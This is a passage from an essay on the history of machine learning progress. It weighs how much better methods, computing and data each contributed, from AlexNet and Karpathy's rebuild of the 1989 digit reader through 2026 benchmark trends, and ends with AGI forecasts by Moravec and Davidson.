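| Back-propagation | 1980s | Not tested separately |
| Weights shared across the image | 1980s | Not tested separately |
| Shifted and mirrored copies of the training images | By the 1990s | Without them, they would have had to use a much smaller network |
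| Rectified linear units | 2010 | A small test network learned six times faster |
| Dropout | 2012 | Prevented substantial overfitting but doubled the training steps |
| A larger network spread over two cards | 2012 | 1.2 points lower error |
| Adjusting each unit's output to its neighbours' | 2012 | 1.2 points lower error |
| Overlapping summaries of neighbouring units | 2012 | 0.3 points lower error |

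Dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer each time the network processes a training example. A unit then can't rely on particular other units, which makes it harder for the network to memorize the training set. Rectified linear units keep the error signal from fading.

The three improvements whose effects were measured reduced error by 2.7 points in total, while a single Toronto network beat the runner-up by 8 points. Most of the lead must therefore have come from the older design, its greater size, or the techniques that made that size practical. Several of the new techniques worked around a shortage. Rectified units saved computing, and the group wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the older kind of unit. Shifted copies of the images and dropout compensated for having too few images. The group split the network in two only because it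 did not fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory.

In their 2017 comments, Krizhevsky and colleagues blame the disappointments of the 1980s on a lack of labelled data and computing, and call Li's collection "the essential missing ingredient". This explanation suits people who had defended neural networks through the lean years, because it means they had been right all along. In the original paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and bigger data sets. That is better evidence because they made the prediction in advance. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three, but researchers had also added layers and made many technical advances by then, so the improvement doesn't show that hardware and data alone would have been enough.

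Training the network once took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, far more than earlier researchers could have used. The workstation that trained the Bell Laboratories digit reader in three days would have needed tens of thousands of years to do the same. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the years before 2010. If that trend had continued, notable systems would not have used this much computing until about 2030. Instead, training compute doubled about every six months from about 2010, though Sevilla and colleagues saw no sudden jump at the transition.

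Without graphics chips, the work would have been possible but slow. At the best speed-up Raina's group measured, five and a half days of computing on the cards would have taken about 13 months on a dual-core processor. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes another way to get more computing power, by linking many ordinary machines in a cluster. A large company could have afforded a cluster, but graphics cards allowed two students and their professor to do the work.

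### The 1989 digit reader on a modern laptop

The contest results compare teams that differed in several ways at once. A better test is to change one thing at a time in an old program, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did in 2022 with LeCun's digit reader. He used the earlier version, which had about 9,760 independent weights, almost four times as many as its successor. LeCun's group had trained it on 7,291 digits, going through them 23 times in three days on a Sun workstation.

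Karpathy rewrote the program in modern software and trained it on a MacBook Air in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times faster than the original. He also tried an expensive graphics chip made for data centres, but it was slower than the laptop because the network was too small to use the chip's full capacity. A researcher with such a chip in 1989 would have needed larger training batches or a larger network to benefit from it.

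Karpathy believed the original images had been lost, so he used digits from a later collection and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. LeCun's group had reported an error rate of 5.0% on 2,007 test digits. Karpathy's copy had 4.1%, close enough to suggest he had rebuilt roughly the same network. He then added modern methods one after another, keeping the same training digits.

| Version | Passes through the training set | Test error | Digits misread |
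|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 program | 23 | 4.1% | 82 |
| Modern way of scoring the outputs | 23 | 4.4% | 87 |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 3.6% | 72 |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.2% | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.6% | 32 |

Modern methods thus removed about 60% of the errors without any new images. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, cite this as evidence that better algorithms certainly contributed to the success of modern image recognition. This result is also the best evidence in this history for the view that early researchers lacked ideas, because the improved program could have run on the old machine, although training it there would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three.

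However, the largest improvement came from shifting the images, which removed 29 of the 50 errors. Shifted copies, like the distorted digits of the 1990s, make up for a shortage of data. They also needed more computing, since Karpathy raised the number of passes from 23 to 60. He found that extra passes alone made little difference.

Next he trained the original 1989 program on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many as before. Its errors fell from 82 to 54. With both the larger training set and the modern methods, it made 24 errors.

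| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| Modern methods | 32 errors | 24 errors |

The value of each change depends on which comes first. Modern methods remove 50 errors if the training set is small but only 30 if it is large. More data removes 28 errors with the old methods but only 8 with the modern ones, and much of that small difference could be chance. Averaging over both orders is a fair way to divide the credit. Methods then account for (50 + 30)/2 = 40 of the 58 errors removed, or 69%, and data for (28 + 8)/2 = 18, or 31%.

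Computing power gets no share in this calculation because Karpathy had plenty, but it would have mattered a great deal in 1989. He trained the old program on the 50,000 digits for 100 passes, about 30 times as much work as the original training. This would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation. With 50,000 labelled digits in 1989, LeCun's group could have tried only about four designs a year if they trained each for that long, so the extra data would have helped them much less than the table suggests.

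The experiment probably overstates the benefit of modern methods a little. Karpathy judged each change on the same 2,007 test digits, so some changes may have looked good only because they suited those digits. He also knew in advance which methods had worked for other people. He ran out of easy improvements at an error rate of about 1.6%, and concluded that if he had been sent back to 1989, the lack of a bigger computer would eventually have stopped his progress.

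### Separating methods, computing and data in image recognition

Digits are much easier than photographs, so a network with a few thousand weights could already do well. Erdil and Besiroglu examined more than 100 systems that researchers had tested on ImageNet. They assumed that the share of pictures a system names correctly on its first guess, P, is the product of two parts, one for computing and one for data:

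$$P = f(C)\,f(D), \qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each part can range from 0 to 1, so a system with huge amounts of computing still does badly if it has too little data, and the reverse. This resembles the scarcest-input model, but with a gradual transition. With their estimates, the two quantities are

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(Y-2012) + 0.154\,\ln c$$

$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,(Y-2012) + 0.063\,\ln d$$

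Y is the year of publication, c is the system's training compute and d is its number of training images, both as multiples of AlexNet's. The terms with Y represent better methods, which get more out of the same compute or images. Changing one input at a time gives the following predictions.

| Change from AlexNet | Predicted accuracy on the first guess |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| Ten times the computing | 66.4% |
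| Ten times the images | 61.9% |
| Methods of 2017 | 73.2% |
| One tenth of the images | 59.3% |

The last row is hard to believe. AlexNet had 60 million weights and was prone to memorizing its training set even with 1.2 million pictures, so it would surely have lost more than 1.4 points with 120,000. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their formula may fail far outside the range of their examples, and that the effect of data was difficult to estimate. Their records start after ImageNet existed, and several of the best-known systems in them were trained on the same images. The study therefore can't show how much researchers gained by getting a million labelled photographs, only what drove progress afterwards.

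Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit among the three causes by averaging over every order in which the inputs could change, as in the calculation for Karpathy's digits. Three inputs can change in six different orders.

| From | To | Better methods | More computing | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | None added |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
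| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 appeared within about five years of AlexNet, and the other two several years later. Methods mattered most in the early years, but computing and data became more important as companies trained much larger systems. Over the whole period, methods and computing contributed about equally. Better methods helped mostly by using computing more efficiently, which produced a gain four to eleven times as large as using data more efficiently.

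Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of four to 25 months. An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured the saving more directly by re-running 15 published programs. The best matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computing, a halving every 16 months. That figure depends on the target accuracy, because an old method can reach an easy target with a bit more computing, which makes the saving small, but might never reach a hard one, which makes the saving look enormous. When Erdil and Besiroglu varied the target in their own model, the halving time ranged from about eight months to less than one month.

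In other fields, researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study that did this for linear programming, a standard method for planning problems such as scheduling. Over about two decades, hardware became 20 times faster and the programs nine times faster. For a harder version of the same problems, the programs became 50 times faster. In computer chess, hardware has been about twice as important as software, which fits Moravec's emphasis on faster machines but gives ideas a larger role than he did. Large contributions from both hardware and software are therefore common in computing, including in machine learning.

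### Could researchers have found the methods without the machines?

These tests measure how well a method works once someone has found it. They can't show whether anyone could have found it, or recognized its value, on the computers of the time.

Researchers could probably have found one of Karpathy's changes, shifting the digits by a pixel, in 1989. The idea is simple, the improvement was large enough to notice on 2,007 test images, and testing it on the 1989 workstation would have taken about eight days. LeCun and his colleagues were training on distorted digits by 1998, so they tried something similar within nine years.

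Rectified linear units, by contrast, hardly improved the results when Karpathy put them into the original network without any other change. A researcher who tried them in 1989 would reasonably have given them up. Their advantage became clear in larger and deeper networks, which few people could train before graphics chips. He also found that some techniques that are now standard only help in networks far bigger than the digit reader. He built a tiny version of the vision transformer, a more recent design, with about as many weights as the old convolutional network and about as much computing. It did worse on digits, so someone who had invented the transformer in 1989 and tested it this way would have had evidence against it.

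Faster machines also let researchers test more ideas, including ones that fail. The five versions in Karpathy's first table would have taken about a month on the old workstation, but he already knew which ideas to try. Someone without that knowledge would have had to test many that failed. The old workstation could run about 120 attempts a year, and the laptop about 350,000. Small test sets also made it harder to tell which ideas worked. With an error rate of 4% on 2,007 digits, chance typically shifts the result by nearly half a percentage point, so a researcher could easily have missed the benefit of a modern rule for adjusting the weights.

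The 69% of the improvement attributed to methods in the digit experiment therefore overstates how much a lack of ideas held researchers back in 1989. Some of those methods came from experiments that were impractical on the computers of the time, so slow computers caused that part of the delay. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge a related problem in their own figures, because some of what they count as better methods is the adaptation of programs to bigger machines. Properly separating the effect of missing ideas from that of slow computers would require capable researchers who knew what modern researchers look for but had only 1989 computers, and no such group has existed.

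## 2012 to 2026: what changed when the inputs grew

In December 2012, after the Toronto group had won the ImageNet contest, 1,676 people attended NIPS (now NeurIPS), the main neural network conference. The 2025 meeting had about 26,400 registrations. The computing used in the largest training runs grew far faster, by more than a million-fold in ten years. If small inputs had held machine learning back, progress should have sped up once they grew.

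### How much each input grew

| Input | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS attendance | 1,676 (2012) | About 26,400 (2025) | 16-fold |
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS | 1,397 (2012) | 21,575 (2025) | 15-fold |
| Operations to train a leading system | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ (AlexNet, 2012) | About 8 × 10²³ (2022) | 1.7 million-fold |
| Text in a large language experiment | 1 billion words (2001) | 1.4 trillion tokens (2022) | About 1,000-fold |

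The attendance figures come from a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). Its separate counts for San Diego, Mexico City and online visitors add up to about 27,300, slightly more than the stated total. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) confirms the number of submissions. The 2012 count comes from Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an unofficial tally.

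Submissions grew by about 23% a year from 2012 to 2025, roughly as fast as the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group, grew in the mid-1970s. But they grew by less than 10% a year until 2015, when there were 1,838, and then climbed to 9,467 by 2020. Most of the newcomers therefore arrived after the first successes with graphics chips and large data sets, so they can't have caused those successes.

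Other conferences are just as crowded. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 16,092 submissions to its 2026 meeting, 24% more than the year before. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of research effort. They exaggerate its growth if each researcher now writes more papers, and they miss company research not submitted to conferences.

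Sevilla and colleagues found that from late 2015 large companies trained a few systems, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo, that used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as other notable systems. Compute for the other systems kept doubling about every six months, while compute for the largest doubled about every ten months. The ten-month estimate is based on only 16 systems, which the researchers first picked out by intuition. Earlier studies with smaller samples had found that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, and took more than two years to double from 2018 to 2020.

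*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a later estimate that the training compute of notable systems grew 4.1-fold a year, again doubling about every six months. Four more years of growth from the 2022 figure would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at the slower rate for the largest systems, or 2 × 10²⁶ at 4.1-fold a year.

Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. If a chip's computing power doubles every two years, it rises 32-fold in a decade, which leaves a factor of about 50,000 to explain between AlexNet and the largest systems of 2022. Companies made up most of that difference by buying more chips and running them for longer. If chips designed for neural networks improved faster than chips in general, this factor overstates the rise in spending. Still, the rise is a sharp break from the period between 1960 and 1990, when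 the cost of a notable training run seems to have stayed roughly level.

Data became plentiful partly because researchers changed the task. ImageNet needed human labels, but a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, so the text supplies the correct answer, as it did in Banko and Brill's billion-word experiment. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

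### What researchers complained about in 2015

In the spring of 2015, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed three young researchers about problems in machine learning that a donor might help solve. Dario Amodei was working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, and Chris Olah had been studying what neural networks do internally. *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* records their views from just before many more people entered the field.

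Steinhardt said about 1,000 people a year submitted papers to the two main conferences, NIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). NIPS alone received 1,838 papers that year, and most papers have several authors, so his figure is too low as a count of everyone involved, though it may be about right for the people who led the work.

Amodei thought competition for funding was less severe than in biology, and Steinhardt worried less about money than about what researchers got credit for. A doctoral student who wanted a top academic job was expected to be first author of about 15 papers, or three a year. This encouraged students to work on problems that already had data, because a new data set took longer to produce than a paper and counted for less. At that rate, a student who spent two years on something like ImageNet would give up six papers. So good data sets could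 stay scarce even when someone was willing to pay for them.

Reviewing also encouraged incremental work. Conference software often assigned a paper to someone who had written the most recent related one, so authors wrote defensively. They were expected to show that a new method beat an old one, but they calculated their scores in such different ways that readers often learned little from the comparisons.

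Olah complained that papers on neural networks often left out training details that others would need to repeat the work. Sonnenburg and his co-authors had made much the same complaint in 2007. Olah added that many researchers outside companies had no equivalent of Google's software for large experiments.

Amodei's own work shows what larger inputs had achieved in speech recognition by then. The best systems got 6% or 7% of words wrong when one person spoke clearly into a good microphone, but about 30% when there was noise or other people were talking. He thought many more people would use them if errors fell to a quarter of that level. To reduce errors, his group could collect more transcribed speech, add noise to quiet recordings, spread a network over many graphics chips, or change the network's design, which was more an art than a science according to the notes.

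The success of training on labelled data had drawn researchers away from other kinds of learning, even though unlabelled data was far more abundant. Yoshua Bengio blamed this on companies' preference for short-term results. The neglect didn't last, because companies later built large language models trained on unlabelled text.

### Measuring progress after 2012

A single benchmark can't follow progress for long. Weak systems all fail a hard test, and strong systems all pass an easy one. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put systems and tests on one scale, using the formula

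$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A system scores 50% when C equals D. The study estimates C at 1.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 2.65 for its GPT-5 (August 2025). The table shows how both would score on three invented benchmarks, all with α = 3.

| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
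|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.96% |
| 2 | 23% | 88% |
| 3.5 | 0.3% | 7% |

Only the middle benchmark clearly shows how far apart the two systems are. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then used a program to find the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. This method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, because other models were tested on both benchmarks. The capability of the best systems rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

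Epoch AI, the research group behind most of this work, publishes a rescaled and updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put GPT-4 at 126, GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. Scores rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

A single number hides differences between systems. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few systems have done well on them. Google DeepMind funded the study and its models are among those ranked, but anyone can check the code and method.

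METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, uses a more concrete measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users that spring, METR could establish only that the figure was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks, so the series can't show how fast progress was in the rest of 2026.

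The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts METR's task length T, in minutes, by the formula

$$T = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. But newer systems do better on nearly every test, so two measures could agree this well even if both missed something important.

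### How much came from better methods

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance 2.8-fold a year, halving it every eight months. It put the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. The 2025 benchmark study used a different method and estimated a higher rate, but describes it as broadly consistent with earlier work.

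The 2024 estimate came from comparing hundreds of published models, which differ in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain experimentally. They took a small modern language model, reversed its improvements one by one, and measured how much more computing it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold reduction, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction, because some of them solved the same problem.

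Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better-chosen training text, the total was under 100-fold. That left a gap of nearly 300-fold between the experiments and the 2024 estimate.

Their explanation is that some methods save more as the amount of computing grows. The main example is the transformer, a design from 2017 that relates each word directly to earlier ones. It replaced the LSTM, the network with a stored value that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had described in 1997, which reads a text one step at a time. Suppose that both designs do equally well at some starting amount of computing, and let C be computing as a multiple of that amount. Suppose also that the LSTM's error falls in proportion to C⁻⁰·⁰⁸ and the transformer's to C⁻⁰·¹⁰. To match an LSTM trained with C, the transformer needs only C⁰·⁸, so it saves a factor of

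$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C^{0.8}} = C^{0.2}$$

With a hundred times the starting amount, the transformer saves a factor of 2.5. With a million times, it saves a factor of 16, without any new invention.

The researchers saw this pattern in their own experiments. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers then extrapolated the trend to the amount of computing used for a notable 2023 system.

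| Change in method | Estimated saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The savings multiply, so each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total. The second row also depends on scale. Researchers following advice from 2020 put most of their extra computing into bigger networks, until Hoffmann's group showed in 2022 that they should increase network size and the amount of text in equal proportion.

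The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data or many small improvements might explain the difference. The figure of 352 is also an extrapolation from very small networks, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to how fast the LSTM's error falls. They tuned both designs the same way, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time learning how to scale LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap with the transformer.

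If these findings are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of increasingly large transformers with one later improvement, using only part of the network for each word, gets 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same series stays twice as efficient and therefore shows no progress. Both calculations are correct, but a forecaster who extends the first trend may be counting the effect of more computing as new ideas.

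### Did progress keep pace with the inputs?

Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, so a tenfold increase took about 20 months. In that time the best systems gained about 0.9 units on the capability scale. By the formula that links capability to task length, that gain corresponds to a rise in task length of about 27-fold.

| Output measure | Change per year | Change per tenfold rise in training compute |
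|---|---|---|
| Capability scale | +0.55 | +0.9 |
| Task length | 7.6-fold | About 27-fold |

The two rows describe the same progress. Returns look steeply diminishing on the capability scale, where each equal step takes ten times as much computing as the one before, but they look increasing when measured by task length, which grew faster than computing. Neither scale is more natural than the other. Task length matters more if the value of an AI system depends on the longest job it can do alone, but a company that needs nearly perfect reliability may gain little from a system that succeeds half the time.

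The comparison also depends on which input is used. If better methods cut the computing needed 2.8-fold a year, then computing and methods together grew nearly 12-fold a year, faster than task length. But task length grew much faster than the number of papers, which rose by about a quarter each year.

Neither output measure covers the lean decades, so they can't show directly whether progress sped up when the inputs did. Error rates allow a rough comparison. In the decade before 1994, word errors in speech recognition fell by about 15% a year, while training compute doubled about every 21 months. From 2012 to 2015, the winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 15.3% to 3.6%, or about 38% a year, while training compute doubled about every six months. In logarithmic terms, errors fell about three times as fast in the later period, while compute grew nearly four times as fast. But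 this compares a mature subject with a new benchmark, where easy improvements were still available, so it probably overstates how much progress sped up.

Progress may have accelerated a second time. In METR's January 2026 table, task length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The general trend in training compute doesn't obviously explain this. A likely cause is that companies began training models to work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, this was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the original training compute. Such models also need more computing to run, which a count of training compute doesn't include.

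### Shortages in new forms

When computing grows 4.1-fold a year and chips improve by about 40%, companies need nearly three times as many chips each year. More chips require more factories and electricity, which take longer to add than software. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued that cost, chip supply and engineering problems made the growth unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun. They had assumed a doubling every 3.4 months, which was too fast. The estimate in 2024 was still 4.1-fold a year, so any general slowdown came later than they suggested.

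A limit on chips or power could also slow the improvement of methods. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, most of the gain from the transformer appears only with large amounts of computing. If computing stopped growing, that part of algorithmic progress would stop too, unless someone found another design with a similar advantage.

The 2022 advice to increase the network and its training text in equal proportion means that the text must grow as the square root of computing. If computing grows 4.1-fold a year, the text must double every year. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, four years of doubling would require about 22 trillion. People don't write twice as much each year, so companies eventually have to reuse text, accept worse text or generate their own. Better selection can help for a while. One large comparison found a data set that gave the same performance with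 a tenth of the computing, though most of the older web collections in the comparison were within a factor of three of one another.

University researchers now have far less computing than the companies whose systems they study. The networks that Gundlach's group trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had at most 29 million weights, about half as many as AlexNet had in 2012. The group needed many training runs, which is one reason to keep each run small, but it then had to extrapolate its results to commercial systems. In its smallest experiments, ten years of better methods may have helped less than ten years of better chips, while companies with the largest computers gained a factor of thousands from better methods.

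This gap affects which ideas researchers find. Karpathy's tiny vision transformer did worse on digits than a design from 1989, and the language transformer's advantage is also modest at small scale. A university group that invents something better today could test it on a small network, see little benefit and drop it. Researchers with one slow workstation faced the same problem, and more computing has not removed it because the scale needed to show that an idea works has also risen.

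Companies that can run the large tests publish less about them. In 2015 Olah worried that as academics moved into companies, fewer results would be published and research would become less open. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the network's size and the computing and data used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Such secrecy also makes estimates of progress less reliable. Gundlach and colleagues could not tell how many developers had followed the 2020 advice on network size, and their list leaves out any method that companies kept secret. Researchers in the 1970s missed back-propagation even though two theses described it, and a method that a company never publishes is even harder to find.

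At the same time, researchers who do publish have trouble getting expert attention. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, more than 13 times as many people as attended the conference in 2012. The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* puts submissions to ICML 2026 at more than 33,000. The organizers found about 800 reviews by people who had used language models despite being assigned to a group that wasn't allowed to, and rejected some 500 papers those people had co-written. The thirty people who met in one room in 1980 could each hear every talk, but a researcher now has to rely on overworked reviewers, and sometimes on a language model, to decide which of tens of thousands of papers to read.

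## Forecasts that count research effort instead of years

In 1998 Hans Moravec argued that about forty years of failure to build human-level AI were not a sign that the task was extremely hard. A failed attempt is evidence of difficulty only if it had some chance of success, and by his figures AI programs had spent thirty years on machines that ran one million instructions per second, a hundred million times slower than the brain. If he was right, forecasters should count the resources researchers had instead of the years that passed. Others have since turned that idea into a calculation, using the number of researchers and the size of training runs.

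### Moravec's forecast and the hardware that followed

Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its switching operations with those of computer circuits. In the 1980s he started instead from the retina. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and he scaled this up by the number of neurons in the brain. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and this raised the estimate tenfold. In 2004 Moravec described how his forecasts had changed as he revised these estimates.

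| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | Expected machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given as much effort as weapons laboratories made | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

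The first two forecasts depended on someone paying for a huge project, and nobody did. By the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, but robotics researchers couldn't use them. The later forecasts required only that computers keep getting cheaper. In his 1998 paper, Moravec expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

That forecast has held up well. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card rated at about 105 trillion operations a second, at a list price of $1,999, which is close to $1,000 in 1998 money. But a buyer still needs the rest of the computer, and programs rarely reach a chip's rated speed, as Moravec found with the Connection Machine. The estimate of the brain's computing speed is also uncertain. A later one by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy was ten times higher, at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

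But a computer that could run a human-level program may be far too slow for developing one. The leading AI systems of 2022 took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train, which would take that graphics card about 240 years. Moravec forecast the price of a machine as fast as a brain, but researchers also have to find and train a program to run on it.

### Laplace's rule and the chance of success in the first year

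In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) without considering how anyone might build it. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people consider the start of AI research. The forecaster receives annual reports on how much effort has gone into AI, but otherwise learns only that nobody has built AGI by 2021.

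Davidson started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who has seen ten sunrises in ten days, and knows nothing else about the sun, should put the chance of another at 11/12. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 16/81 chance, about 20%, over the 16 years to the end of 2036.

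But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The answer also depends on how long each attempt, or trial, is assumed to last, which is an arbitrary choice. The ten-year chance is 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if it lasts a month.

Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial. If this chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance in the next trial is 1/(N + n). The next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the one after that with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Multiplying these together cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

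$$P = \frac{m}{(N-1) + n + m}$$

His preferred first-year chance is 1/300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, P is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or about 4.2%. Trying other first-year chances shows how much the past failures affect the result.

| Chance in the first year | Chance over 16 years, before any failures | Chance over 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
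| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure to build AGI should greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but hardly change the forecast of someone who began with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year. That starting estimate implies an even chance of AGI within 299 years and a 25% chance within 100. Davidson concluded that the failures alone can't justify a forecast much below 5% for 2036, and that such a forecast has to come mainly from having thought AGI very hard before anyone tried to build it.

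In the formula, the number of imaginary successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Davidson usually sets it at one, so an initial chance of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failures. With ten imaginary successes it would fall only to 1/110, as if the forecaster had been almost certain of the difficulty from the start. With half a success, which he also considers reasonable, the 4.2% becomes 3.6%.

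To choose the first-year chance, he compared AGI with four other groups of things.

| Comparison | Reasoning | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 11 successes took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten are in progress, and fewer than one in two decades seems likely | Below 1/100 |
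| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. The conjectures provide the best data but have the least in common with AGI. He thinks someone could reasonably choose numbers at least three times higher or lower than his. Tripling the first-year chance raises the forecast from 4.2% to about 9%, and cutting it to a third lowers the forecast to about 1.5%.

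### Counting growth in total research

A calendar year of work by thirty people counts the same in this calculation as a year of work by thirty thousand. To include the size of the field, Davidson needed a formula linking research to progress, much like the production function that Robin Hanson had asked Moravec for in 1998. He used one from the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L\,A^{\varphi}$$

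A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new research. If φ is positive, better technology makes researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas become harder to find. L counts only people, so the formula leaves out research by AI systems.

Let R be the total number of researcher-years worked so far. Dividing both sides by A to the power φ and adding up over time shows that, if φ is below 1,

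$$A \propto R^{\,1/(1-\varphi)}$$

If φ is 0.5, A grows as the square of R, so 1% more total research improves the technology by 2.01%. If φ is −1, it improves by about 0.5%. In either case, each 1% increase in total research produces the same percentage improvement as the one before. Davidson then assumed that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1% increase in total research therefore also has a constant chance of producing AGI, and he used that increase as his new trial.

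The history of research in general supports the first assumption, that φ is below 1. The number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ had been 1, technology should have improved faster and faster. The second assumption is a judgement that suits someone who can't say whether AGI needs ten times as much research as people have done so far or ten thousand times as much.

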